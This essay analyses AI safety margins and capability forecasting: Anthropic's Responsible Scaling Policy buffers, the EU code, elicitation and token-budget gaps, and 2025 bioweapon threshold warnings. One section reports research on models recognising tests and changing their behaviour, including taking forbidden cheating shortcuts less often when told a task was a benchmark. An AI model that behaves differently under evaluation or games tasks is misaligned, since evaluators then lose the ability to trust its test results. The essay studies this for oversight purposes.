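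In 2018 the IPCC put human-caused warming at 1.0 °C in 2017 and the rate at 0.2 °C per decade, which leads to crossing 1.5 °C in about 2042. With today's methods, the estimate for 2017 is 1.12 °C, which alone moves the crossing to 2036. Raising the rate to the current 0.27 °C per decade moves it to 2031. The underestimates of 2017 warming and of the rate each contributed about half of the error. The IPCC was open about the uncertainty in its forecast, but anyone who planned around the middle of the range would have lost about ten years of preparation.

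More recent forecasts have held steady. Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* put a lasting crossing of 1.5 °C about five years away, and a year later the estimate is still around 2030. Live Science's *It's official* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) expected the crossing within the next decade. By September 2026, a UNEP report said "in the next few years", according to The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026).

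All these dates depend on what counts as crossing. The average temperature of 2024 was more than 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level, but human-caused warming that year was 1.36 °C. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and unusually warm North Atlantic waters added the rest. If a single year above 1.5 °C counted as crossing, the world would have crossed in 2024 and gone back below the threshold in 2025, when observed warming fell to 1.39 °C.

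UNEP therefore uses an average over several decades, and the United Nations did not treat 2024 as a breach of the Paris Agreement. Averaging filters out the weather but delays the result. If human-caused warming passes 1.5 °C in 2030, a twenty-year average centred on that year will not be complete until about 2040. At the present rate, even the average of the past ten years, which was 1.26 °C in 2025, would not reach 1.5 °C until about 2034. The annual estimate of human-caused warming avoids most of this delay by removing natural variation statistically, but it relies on models. An AI developer faces the same choice when one of several test runs exceeds a threshold.

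### A usable forecast and a weak response

Climate forecasters had advantages that are rare elsewhere. They agreed on what to measure, the global average surface temperature compared with 1850–1900. They also knew what drives it, and that driver changes slowly. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade and 1.7 percent a year in the decade before. The relation between emissions and temperature has stayed nearly linear, so human-caused warming has "evolved steadily and predictably", as Forster and colleagues put it. A developer forecasting how much a model will help a novice can count training compute, but has no agreed measure of the help and no constant for converting compute into it. If climate scientists could still be ten years out, AI forecasters should expect large errors relative to the time they have.

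Governments had more than a decade's notice from the forecasts, but their response has fallen far short. The Global Carbon Project projects record emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and land use in 2026. Fossil emissions alone will probably fall by 0.4 percent, but Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes this largely to the oil shock that followed the Iran conflict. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) finds that climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years" and that current policies lead to 2.7 °C of warming by 2100.

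UNEP now calls crossing 1.5 °C "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Even in its lowest scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C before declining, and that scenario requires emission cuts of 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. Existing pledges would cut emissions by 5–8 percent by 2030 and 11–15 percent by 2035 if governments kept all of them.

Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. The warnings may have contributed to this, but cheaper technology could have done much of it anyway, and there is no good way to separate the two effects.

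One likely reason for the weak response is that the Paris Agreement does not require any government to do anything differently when the budget runs out. At emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year, the 30 billion tonnes that allowed an 83 percent chance of staying below 1.5 °C ran out around the middle of September 2026.

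## Anthropic's 2023 compute buffer and the margins written since

In a policy published in September 2023, Anthropic attached a consequence to its thresholds, which the signatories of the Paris Agreement had not done for theirs. It promised to test its models for dangerous abilities as they grew, and to pause training if a model triggered a test before the matching safeguards were ready. It also set a numerical margin for how early the tests should trigger. Anthropic dropped that number thirteen months later because it could not confidently predict how large a margin it needed.

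### The 2023 protocol

The Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. An ability counted even if it took further training to bring out, as long as that training cost less than 1% as much as the original, because someone who stole the model could do the same.

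Anthropic (2023) explained that stopping just short of ASL-3 is difficult because models come in discrete sizes and serious tests take time. The company therefore designed its tests to trigger below the level of concern, aiming for a sixfold gap in effective compute. It would run the tests each time effective compute quadrupled, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The gap was larger than the fourfold interval so that training could safely continue during the tests.

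The autonomy tests were tasks that would take an expert roughly two to eight hours, such as planting a backdoor in an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that developers could easily improve on a 10% success rate. A model set off the alarm if it passed at least half of the tasks. The policy listed five tasks as placeholders.

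Under this rule, the alarm can easily go off while the model still fails more than nine tries out of ten. If the five tasks are equally hard, a model that succeeds on 7% of its tries has about an even chance of passing any one task, and so about an even chance of passing at least three of the five.

Anthropic also planned its responses in advance:

| Finding | Planned response |
|---|---|
| A test goes off and the next level's security is ready | Switch the security on and continue training |
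| Security is not ready, but the test went off more than sixfold early and the model is not close to the next level | Write new tests and update the policy before training resumes |
| Security is not ready and the model is close to the next level | Keep training paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its security in place |
| The model has already passed the next level | Lock down the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), decide whether to delete them, and investigate |
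| A released model turns out to be able to pass the tests after all | Stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies |

The fourth row covers overshoot, where the margin has failed. In the last row, Anthropic expected the buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

### How much time a factor of six provides

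If a model falls just short of setting off the alarm, its effective compute can quadruple before the next test, which leaves a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 from the sixfold buffer.

Converting these factors into months requires a growth rate. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an example in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a factor of f takes 12 × ln(f) ÷ ln(9) months:

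| Part of the buffer | Factor | Months at ninefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole buffer | 6 | 9.8 |
| Growth before the next test | 4 | 7.6 |
| What remains at that test | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Two months is long enough for the couple of weeks of close testing that the Frontier Model Forum expects, but far too short to build safeguards. Anthropic was already preparing its ASL-3 measures in September 2023 and activated them twenty months later, in May 2025. It might have worked faster under pressure, but effective compute grows 39-fold over twenty months at this rate.

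A factor of 1.5 was enough for the 2023 policy only because training would stop. The time needed to build safeguards is often the largest term in the earlier margin formula, and a pause removes that term, so a company that doesn't intend to pause needs a much wider margin.

The three-monthly tests did little to solve this problem, because Anthropic used them to recheck its best existing model, while a larger model still in training was covered by the fourfold rule. Fully testing the larger model every three months would have left most of the buffer intact, since effective compute grows only 1.7-fold in that time at this rate.

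Compute also grows less evenly than a yearly average implies. If a training run lasts 100 days at a steady pace and ends with 16 times the compute of the last model tested, it reaches four times that compute on day 25 and six times on day 37. That leaves twelve days for testing, instead of two months at the average rate. Tests on a partly trained model are also harder to interpret, because the model has not yet been fine-tuned. Anthropic left open the possibility of testing at every doubling of compute once models became more dangerous, which would leave a factor of three, or six months at the average rate.

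### Knowing that a test goes off six times early

To check the size of the buffer, a developer has to know how much effective compute a model needs to trigger the test and how much it needs to gain the dangerous ability. The developer can find the first amount by testing models of different sizes. In 2023 no model had the dangerous ability, so developers had to extrapolate the second.

The autonomy test shows how much depends on that extrapolation. A success rate of 7% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 14. If the real danger begins when a model succeeds on half its tries, at odds of 1 to 1, the odds have to rise 14-fold after the alarm. If they rise in proportion to effective compute, the buffer is a factor of 14, more than twice what Anthropic intended. If they rise with the square of effective compute, the buffer is only 3.7, and a model could go from just below the alarm to beyond the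 danger level between two tests. The buffer equals the intended six if the odds rise with roughly the 1.5th power of effective compute. Anthropic justified the 50% pass mark only as a conservative choice.

For biological weapons, the problem was worse, because Anthropic was still working out with outside experts which abilities mattered.

There is also no safe way to check the buffer directly, since that would mean training the model further until it became dangerous. Under the policy, an alarm that came too early was easier to correct than one that came too late. Investigators could examine the paused model and find it harmless, but they would discover that an alarm was late only after the model had overshot the threshold.

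### The dispute over yellow lines

When Anthropic evaluated Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it called the dangerous abilities "red lines" and the test results that would set off an alarm "yellow lines". A yellow-line test could be simpler than the real task, as long as any model with the red-line ability would also pass it. For example, testers could leave out the step of registering a misspelled web address, since the number of good misspellings is limited.

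A model reached the yellow line for autonomy if it passed at least half of five tasks, with one success in ten tries counting as a pass. But the main text of the 2023 policy had used a 50% success rate on such tasks to define ASL-3 itself. A critic accused Anthropic of downgrading a threshold to a warning after the fact. Anthropic staff replied that only the terminology had changed. The critic withdrew the accusation after another reader pointed out that the definition could refer to a whole class of tasks, for which the five were placeholders.

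The wording was nonetheless confusing. If passing the test makes a model ASL-3, the alarm and the threshold coincide, leaving no buffer. Claude 3 Opus reached neither line, so the ambiguity had no practical effect at the time.

Anthropic's teams also informally estimated a 30% chance that three more months of work on elicitation, with no further pretraining, would take Claude 3 Opus past the autonomy yellow line. They gave the same probability for crossing at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyberattacks. One contributor to the estimates thought it reasonable to continue because the yellow lines were sixfold below real danger. That argument depends on how good the evidence for the factor of six is. The forecast is also hard to score, since Anthropic replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks in a later round of tests.

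### From six times to "sufficiently far"

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and acknowledged several lapses, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It had not explicitly designed the tests in one unnamed domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates.

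Anthropic judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Smooth improvement makes a sudden leap between two tests less likely, but it doesn't show how far away the danger is, and the buffer was supposed to guarantee that distance.

The new version of the policy dropped the factor of six. It kept the fourfold interval but moved the tests from every three months to every six, because the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than well. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute triples in six months. Anthropic now had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, instead of relying on fixed tests and a fixed buffer. The Anthropic changelog describes precise buffers as a goal that the science of testing is not yet mature enough to meet.

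The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force from May 2025 required testers to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. They had to leave some headroom in case someone fine-tuned or stole the model in the following months, although Anthropic admitted that estimating these effects was very difficult. They also made informal forecasts of how the model would score in the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could allow less than a fourfold increase before the next safeguards were in place.

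The burden of proof had also shifted. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough from a threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed it. This margin is sensible when nobody can measure the distance, because it widens as the tests become less informative, while a sixfold compute buffer stays the same size however poor the evidence for it is. But the company decides for itself what counts as sufficient, and critics complained that without numbers it could loosen its standards as models improved.

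Anthropic had already turned one threshold into what was in effect an alert line. The ability to complete software tasks of two to eight hours, which was close to the 2023 threshold for autonomy, became a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic was to start testing for more advanced research abilities and have its ASL-3 security ready or nearly ready. Anthropic made the change because it decided that such abilities did not require ASL-3 safeguards after all.

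In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another margin, its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 and the tests for it before training its first ASL-3 model. The promise was meant to ensure that the company never reached one level without knowing where the next began. Anthropic said the rule was needlessly complex because thresholds for different dangers do not fall into neat levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of breaking an early promise when it released Claude Opus 4. The newsletter later clarified that a marked-up version of the policy, linked from Anthropic's website, did discuss the change.

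### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" at each threshold that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot say in much detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

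The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its frontier competitors have strong safety measures. In an April update, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

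Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences for the company were so severe. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will weaken their own promises. They also object that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Even so, they came to view the new policy more favourably than they did at first. The old pledge to pause had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards, and they already doubted that Anthropic would keep it. They prefer an honest account of the constraints to a promise the company would break.

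If the doubts about the pause were justified, the 2023 margin was much thinner than it looked. A factor of 1.5 was adequate for a company that would stop training, but far too small for one that would continue for the many months it takes to build safeguards. Losing the pause is therefore more serious than losing the factor of six, which Anthropic had never been able to verify.

The rewrite replaces the fixed testing interval with public Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significant additional risks. Some caution remains in the wording of the thresholds. The sabotage threshold applies once it is "plausible" that a model could do lasting damage, before anyone has shown that it can. For automated research, Anthropic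 says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, but it does not define any.

### The European code's margin

While Anthropic was loosening its margin, the European Commission included a safety margin in its voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code lets each company choose the size of its margin, as long as it is "appropriate" to the risk.

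Anthropic's buffer measured how far a model's ability was from a threshold. Under the European code, a company also applies the margin at a different point, when it decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. It may therefore release a model well past a capability threshold if its safeguards are strong enough, after allowing for people getting around them.

In other respects the code is stricter than Anthropic's current policy. A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it has to act before proceeding, for example by restricting the model's release or adding safeguards. The code makes no exception for companies whose competitors are less careful. Companies also have to define at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached, so there is always a next threshold to measure against. This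 requirement is close to the rule that Anthropic abandoned in March 2025.

Several other rules support the duty to forecast when a company will reach the next risk tier. Companies must use their best efforts to collect relevant evidence after release. Before putting a model on the market, they must send the EU's AI Office a report detailing the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. The report must also describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in ability. Officials could compare the forecasts in successive reports with what happened next, which outsiders could rarely do with Anthropic's internal forecasts.

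The companies' voluntary frameworks don't fully show how they apply these rules. When the Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks with the code in November 2025, Anthropic's latest version dated from May and OpenAI's from April, before the Commission published the final code in July. Anthropic has since set out how it meets its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy need not contain the margin it uses in Europe. For companies writing a framework to fit the code, METR (2025) published a template in August that includes a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers.

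Whether anyone checks the forecasts depends on the AI Office. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter. In a statement, they warned that the office had capable staff but too few of them, and that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

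## How much ability ordinary testing misses

The European code requires companies to allow for abilities that their tests failed to draw out. A model that passes a test can do the task, but one that fails may also be able to do it, because the testers may have written poor instructions, left out a useful tool or stopped the run too soon. A test score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI that can hack, points out that an outsider with better software around the model, more computing power or different hunches can get more out of it than its developer did.

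The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability testers draw out of a model and the ability someone else could draw out. Outsiders keep improving their methods, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that these often advance quickly after a model's release, so a safety margin has to cover the gap as it will be months later. The Forum advises testers to match the effort a realistic attacker would make, and to use versions of the model that rarely refuse and have had extra training in the dangerous skill. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still restrict access if the gap turns out larger than expected, but it can't do so once it has published the weights, so the margin for a published model has to last indefinitely.

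### Converting gains into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the gap in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as tools, better prompts and scaffolding (a program that leads the model through a task in steps). Gains on different tests are hard to compare, so they converted each into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

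Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. Where they could, they looked for cases where a small improved model had beaten a larger one without the improvement. Toolformer, for example, has 6.7 billion parameters and can use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so tool use helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

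Other estimates relied on a curve relating scores to compute. In one experiment, training a checker to grade every step of a mathematical solution, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. A model with 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

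| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that explores several lines of attack | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| A checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
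| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Anthropic's 2023 policy used the same 1% limit to decide which abilities counted. GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million, so 1% is $500,000, and some techniques would need only $5,000. GPT-3.5 using the LATS agent beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, an early case of an existing model doing far more than it had seemed able to.

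If testers overlook a technique equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, a sixfold compute buffer shrinks to 1.2-fold, which is one month of growth at the ninefold yearly rate used earlier. A technique equivalent to a 20-fold increase exceeds the whole buffer by more than a factor of three. To cover both that technique and fourfold growth between tests, a developer would need an 80-fold margin, or two years of growth.

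These figures probably overstate what a competent tester misses. They compare each technique with a model that lacks it, but a technique that testers already use adds nothing to what they miss. Many gains are also limited to certain tasks. Training a model to follow instructions improved its instruction-following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but gave no gain on many other language tests. Papers that introduce a technique tend to report results on tasks it suits. Converting results into equivalent compute can also be unreliable, as on one mathematics test where the logarithmic curve gave a gain of 1.2 million times. However, people can combine techniques, and Davidson and colleagues could not tell how large the total gain might become.

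### METR's attempt to improve GPT-4

METR (2024) measured the gap directly on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and research questions. A simple agent built on the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. The same agent succeeded 30% of the time with the version OpenAI released in June 2023, which had been further trained to follow instructions and use tools. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

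OpenAI's further training multiplied the model's odds of success by about 8, and METR's work multiplied them by 1.4. The factor of 1.4 happens to equal the missed ability in the earlier margin example. These results suggest that a modest allowance could be enough for a model that its developer has already fine-tuned well, but that testing a raw model in the middle of training will miss most of what the finished model can do.

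METR was cautious about the result because its tasks weren't dangerous ones, it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface, and it still expected substantial room for improvement. Testers can also make a model perform below its ability without noticing. Two popular open-source agent programs performed worse than METR's simplest agent when using the same model.

### Larger budgets for each attempt

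METR's agents could use up to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on each task, and their performance had levelled off by that point. Two years later, a limit of that size would have hidden much of what models could do on hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing company Irregular, allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models from November 2025 onward benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the full budget cost around $10, which almost any attacker could afford.

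AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gap in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. If a developer had set its alert line at two hours, that model would have been far below the line in a standard test and at twice the line in a longer one.

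A sevenfold gap is 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated that horizons on these tasks double every 4.7 months, so testing with the smaller budget missed about 13 months of progress. A second method gives a similar result. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much compute when the model is used. At that rate, a 20-fold larger token budget is equivalent to 8.5 times as much training compute, or about a year of growth. The rate varies by task, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

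If a gap of this size raises missed ability from 1.4 to 7 in the earlier margin example, and everything else stays the same, the margin widens from 4 to about 20 and the trigger for a threshold of 80 drops from 20 to 4. A developer would do better to raise the budget in its tests, which closes much of the gap, than to accept such a low trigger.

Small token budgets understate ability most on long tasks, which is where thresholds tend to lie. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. In one AISI exercise, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. In an earlier study of two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required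 no technical skill from the person running the model.

Outside hacking, the gap varies widely. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five public benchmarks, with more tokens than published tests usually allow:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
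| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The software benchmark results look reassuring partly because the usual token budgets are already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is better evidence of a real ceiling, since a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is very imprecise because it is based on only 12 problems.

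AISI's explanation is that more tokens help when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and do little when it gets no feedback. Experiments with repeated answers partly support this. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer again added 9 points when they received no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was right. Hackers, unlike exam candidates, get this kind of feedback, because they find out at once whether an attack has worked. Ordinary tests may miss less of a model's ability to give written advice on biology, although none of these benchmarks tested help with biological weapons. The experiments also didn't change the models' weights, so they don't measure how much ability an attacker could add by fine-tuning.

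### Methods that nobody has invented yet

A developer that repeated METR's experiment in 2024 would have seen performance level off before 500,000 tokens. It would have had little reason to allow for token budgets a hundred times larger, because the models of the time lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes, so they could not use the extra tokens. Later models were better at keeping track of their work and recovering from mistakes, and software that summarises earlier steps let them keep working past the limit of what they can read at once.

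The gap can also widen while the test stays the same. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that always tests at the smaller budget would underestimate both how close its models are to a threshold and how fast they are approaching it.

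The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers either leave a safety margin for better techniques or treat test results as valid for a limited time. An expiry date handles new techniques better, because nobody can know how large a margin to leave for a technique that doesn't exist yet. But it works only if the developer can still act on the results of a new test, and a developer that has published a model's weights can do little.

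### Models that suspect a test

A safety margin multiplies the model's measured ability by some factor, which works only if the model was trying. If a model holds back because it suspects it is being tested, it can score anywhere from its true ability down to zero, and no factor corrects for that.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's behavioral audits, in which investigators examined the models' internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, they judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. These counts can include suspicion that the model never put into words, but some models do voice it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety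 tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro remarked in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

The size of suspicion's effect on results is less clear, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving hardly any estimate of it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment with one task that invites cheating. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, which went from 57% to 53%.

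*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions for a correct description and a false one.

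These experiments, which concern conduct, show that a model's guess about a test can change the result a great deal, in a direction that testers can't assume beforehand. They do not show that models hide dangerous skills, but they do mean that a developer needs separate evidence that a low score reflects low ability, such as a comparison with the model's performance in real use.

### Whether developers can budget for the gap

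METR's 2024 result gave some support to the view that gains after training are small enough to cover with a fixed allowance. AISI's data offer a better argument, because the gains they show are sometimes large but follow a regular pattern. On its hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a rise of 5.4 points per doubling. A tester who measured 5%, 10% and 16% at 2, 4 and 8 million tokens could extend the line to predict 30% at 50 million without doing the longest runs. AISI is working on forecasts of this kind.

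But the pattern describes one model at a time, and much of the surprise has come from new models. The ability to use very large token budgets spread quickly around November 2025. Before then, extra tokens had rarely helped. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues had similarly noticed that many techniques worked only once models were large enough. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict later gains in compute-equivalent terms, and warned that their draft contained a lot of guesswork.

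AISI has had to revise its forecasts quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that hacking ability doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, and it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump. Such revisions reflect both better models and better ways of using them, so they don't isolate the gains made after training.

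On this evidence, a developer can allow for the effect of a known technique after trying it on the model in question, but an estimate from the previous model is unreliable. Measuring the gap again for a new model need not be expensive. AISI's suite has 71 short hacking tasks, and five attempts at each would cost about $3,500 at $10 a run. Finding the time may be harder. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time before each release, and a hurried test is likely to miss more of a model's ability.

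## The warnings before the biological-weapons thresholds of 2025

In February 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each warned that their models were close to a threshold for biological weapons. Within five months each had released a model under the safeguards it had planned for models beyond that threshold. Neither company had shown that its model could help a novice as much as the threshold describes, but their tests could no longer rule it out. Volunteers in a later laboratory trial gained little from the models of the time, so the warnings may have been false alarms.

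### What the thresholds cover

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 allowed. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Anthropic compares the model with the tools of 2023, so other things being equal, a model has to offer slightly more help to reach Anthropic's threshold than OpenAI's.

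Both companies also had a higher threshold. OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold covered models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

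### OpenAI's warnings from February to July

OpenAI gave its earliest warning in the *Deep Research System Card* (25 February 2025). Deep research is a model that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI rated it as medium risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Several tests indicated that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of helping novices meaningfully, and the company expected them to cross the High threshold "in the near future". It gave no date or probability, but said it was investing more in safeguards and in harder tests.

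In April OpenAI judged that its next major models, o3 and o4-mini, were below the High threshold in every category. On 18 June, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High. The company considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological threat to occur before deciding how strong the safeguards should be, and it had already applied early versions of them to o3. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast the next day, describing High as OpenAI's top risk tier, although Critical is above it.

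On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. The release came 142 days after the February warning and 29 days after the June forecast.

A developer starting from nothing could do little to build safeguards in 29 days. OpenAI also tests its models during training, so by June it may well have seen early results for the model it was about to release. The February warning is a better example of a forecast. Its 142 days' notice was useful mainly because work on safeguards had already begun, and "near future" was vague enough that a release in 2026 might also have fit.

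The lead time also ends at a decision by OpenAI, because nobody observed when the ability itself emerged. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model met its definition of High. The scores don't show a clear jump either. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, and even the much older GPT-4o had beaten the average human score of 40%.

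On another test, models had to find and fix serious errors in laboratory protocols. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but below the median expert's 42%. In April OpenAI had reported 43% for o3, then lowered the figure after removing more results that could have come from answers on the web. The corrected score put o3 below the median expert too, although OpenAI had placed o3 below High and ChatGPT agent at High.

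Outside testers found a larger difference between ChatGPT agent and o3. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that ChatGPT agent was about as good as o3 on most tasks but better at those that required combining many sources. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the model and rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They also found mistakes that could waste months of a moderately experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

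OpenAI explained that each recent improvement might look minor by itself, but that several together could take a model across the threshold. This is a good reason to act without a visible jump, because a company that compares each model only with the one before may never see a difference large enough to prompt action. The exact timing was still somewhat arbitrary, since OpenAI could have defended the same decision one model earlier or later.

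### Claude Opus 4 against its preset lines

Anthropic gave a more specific warning when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, writing that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would require ASL-3 safeguards. About three months later, in May, it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

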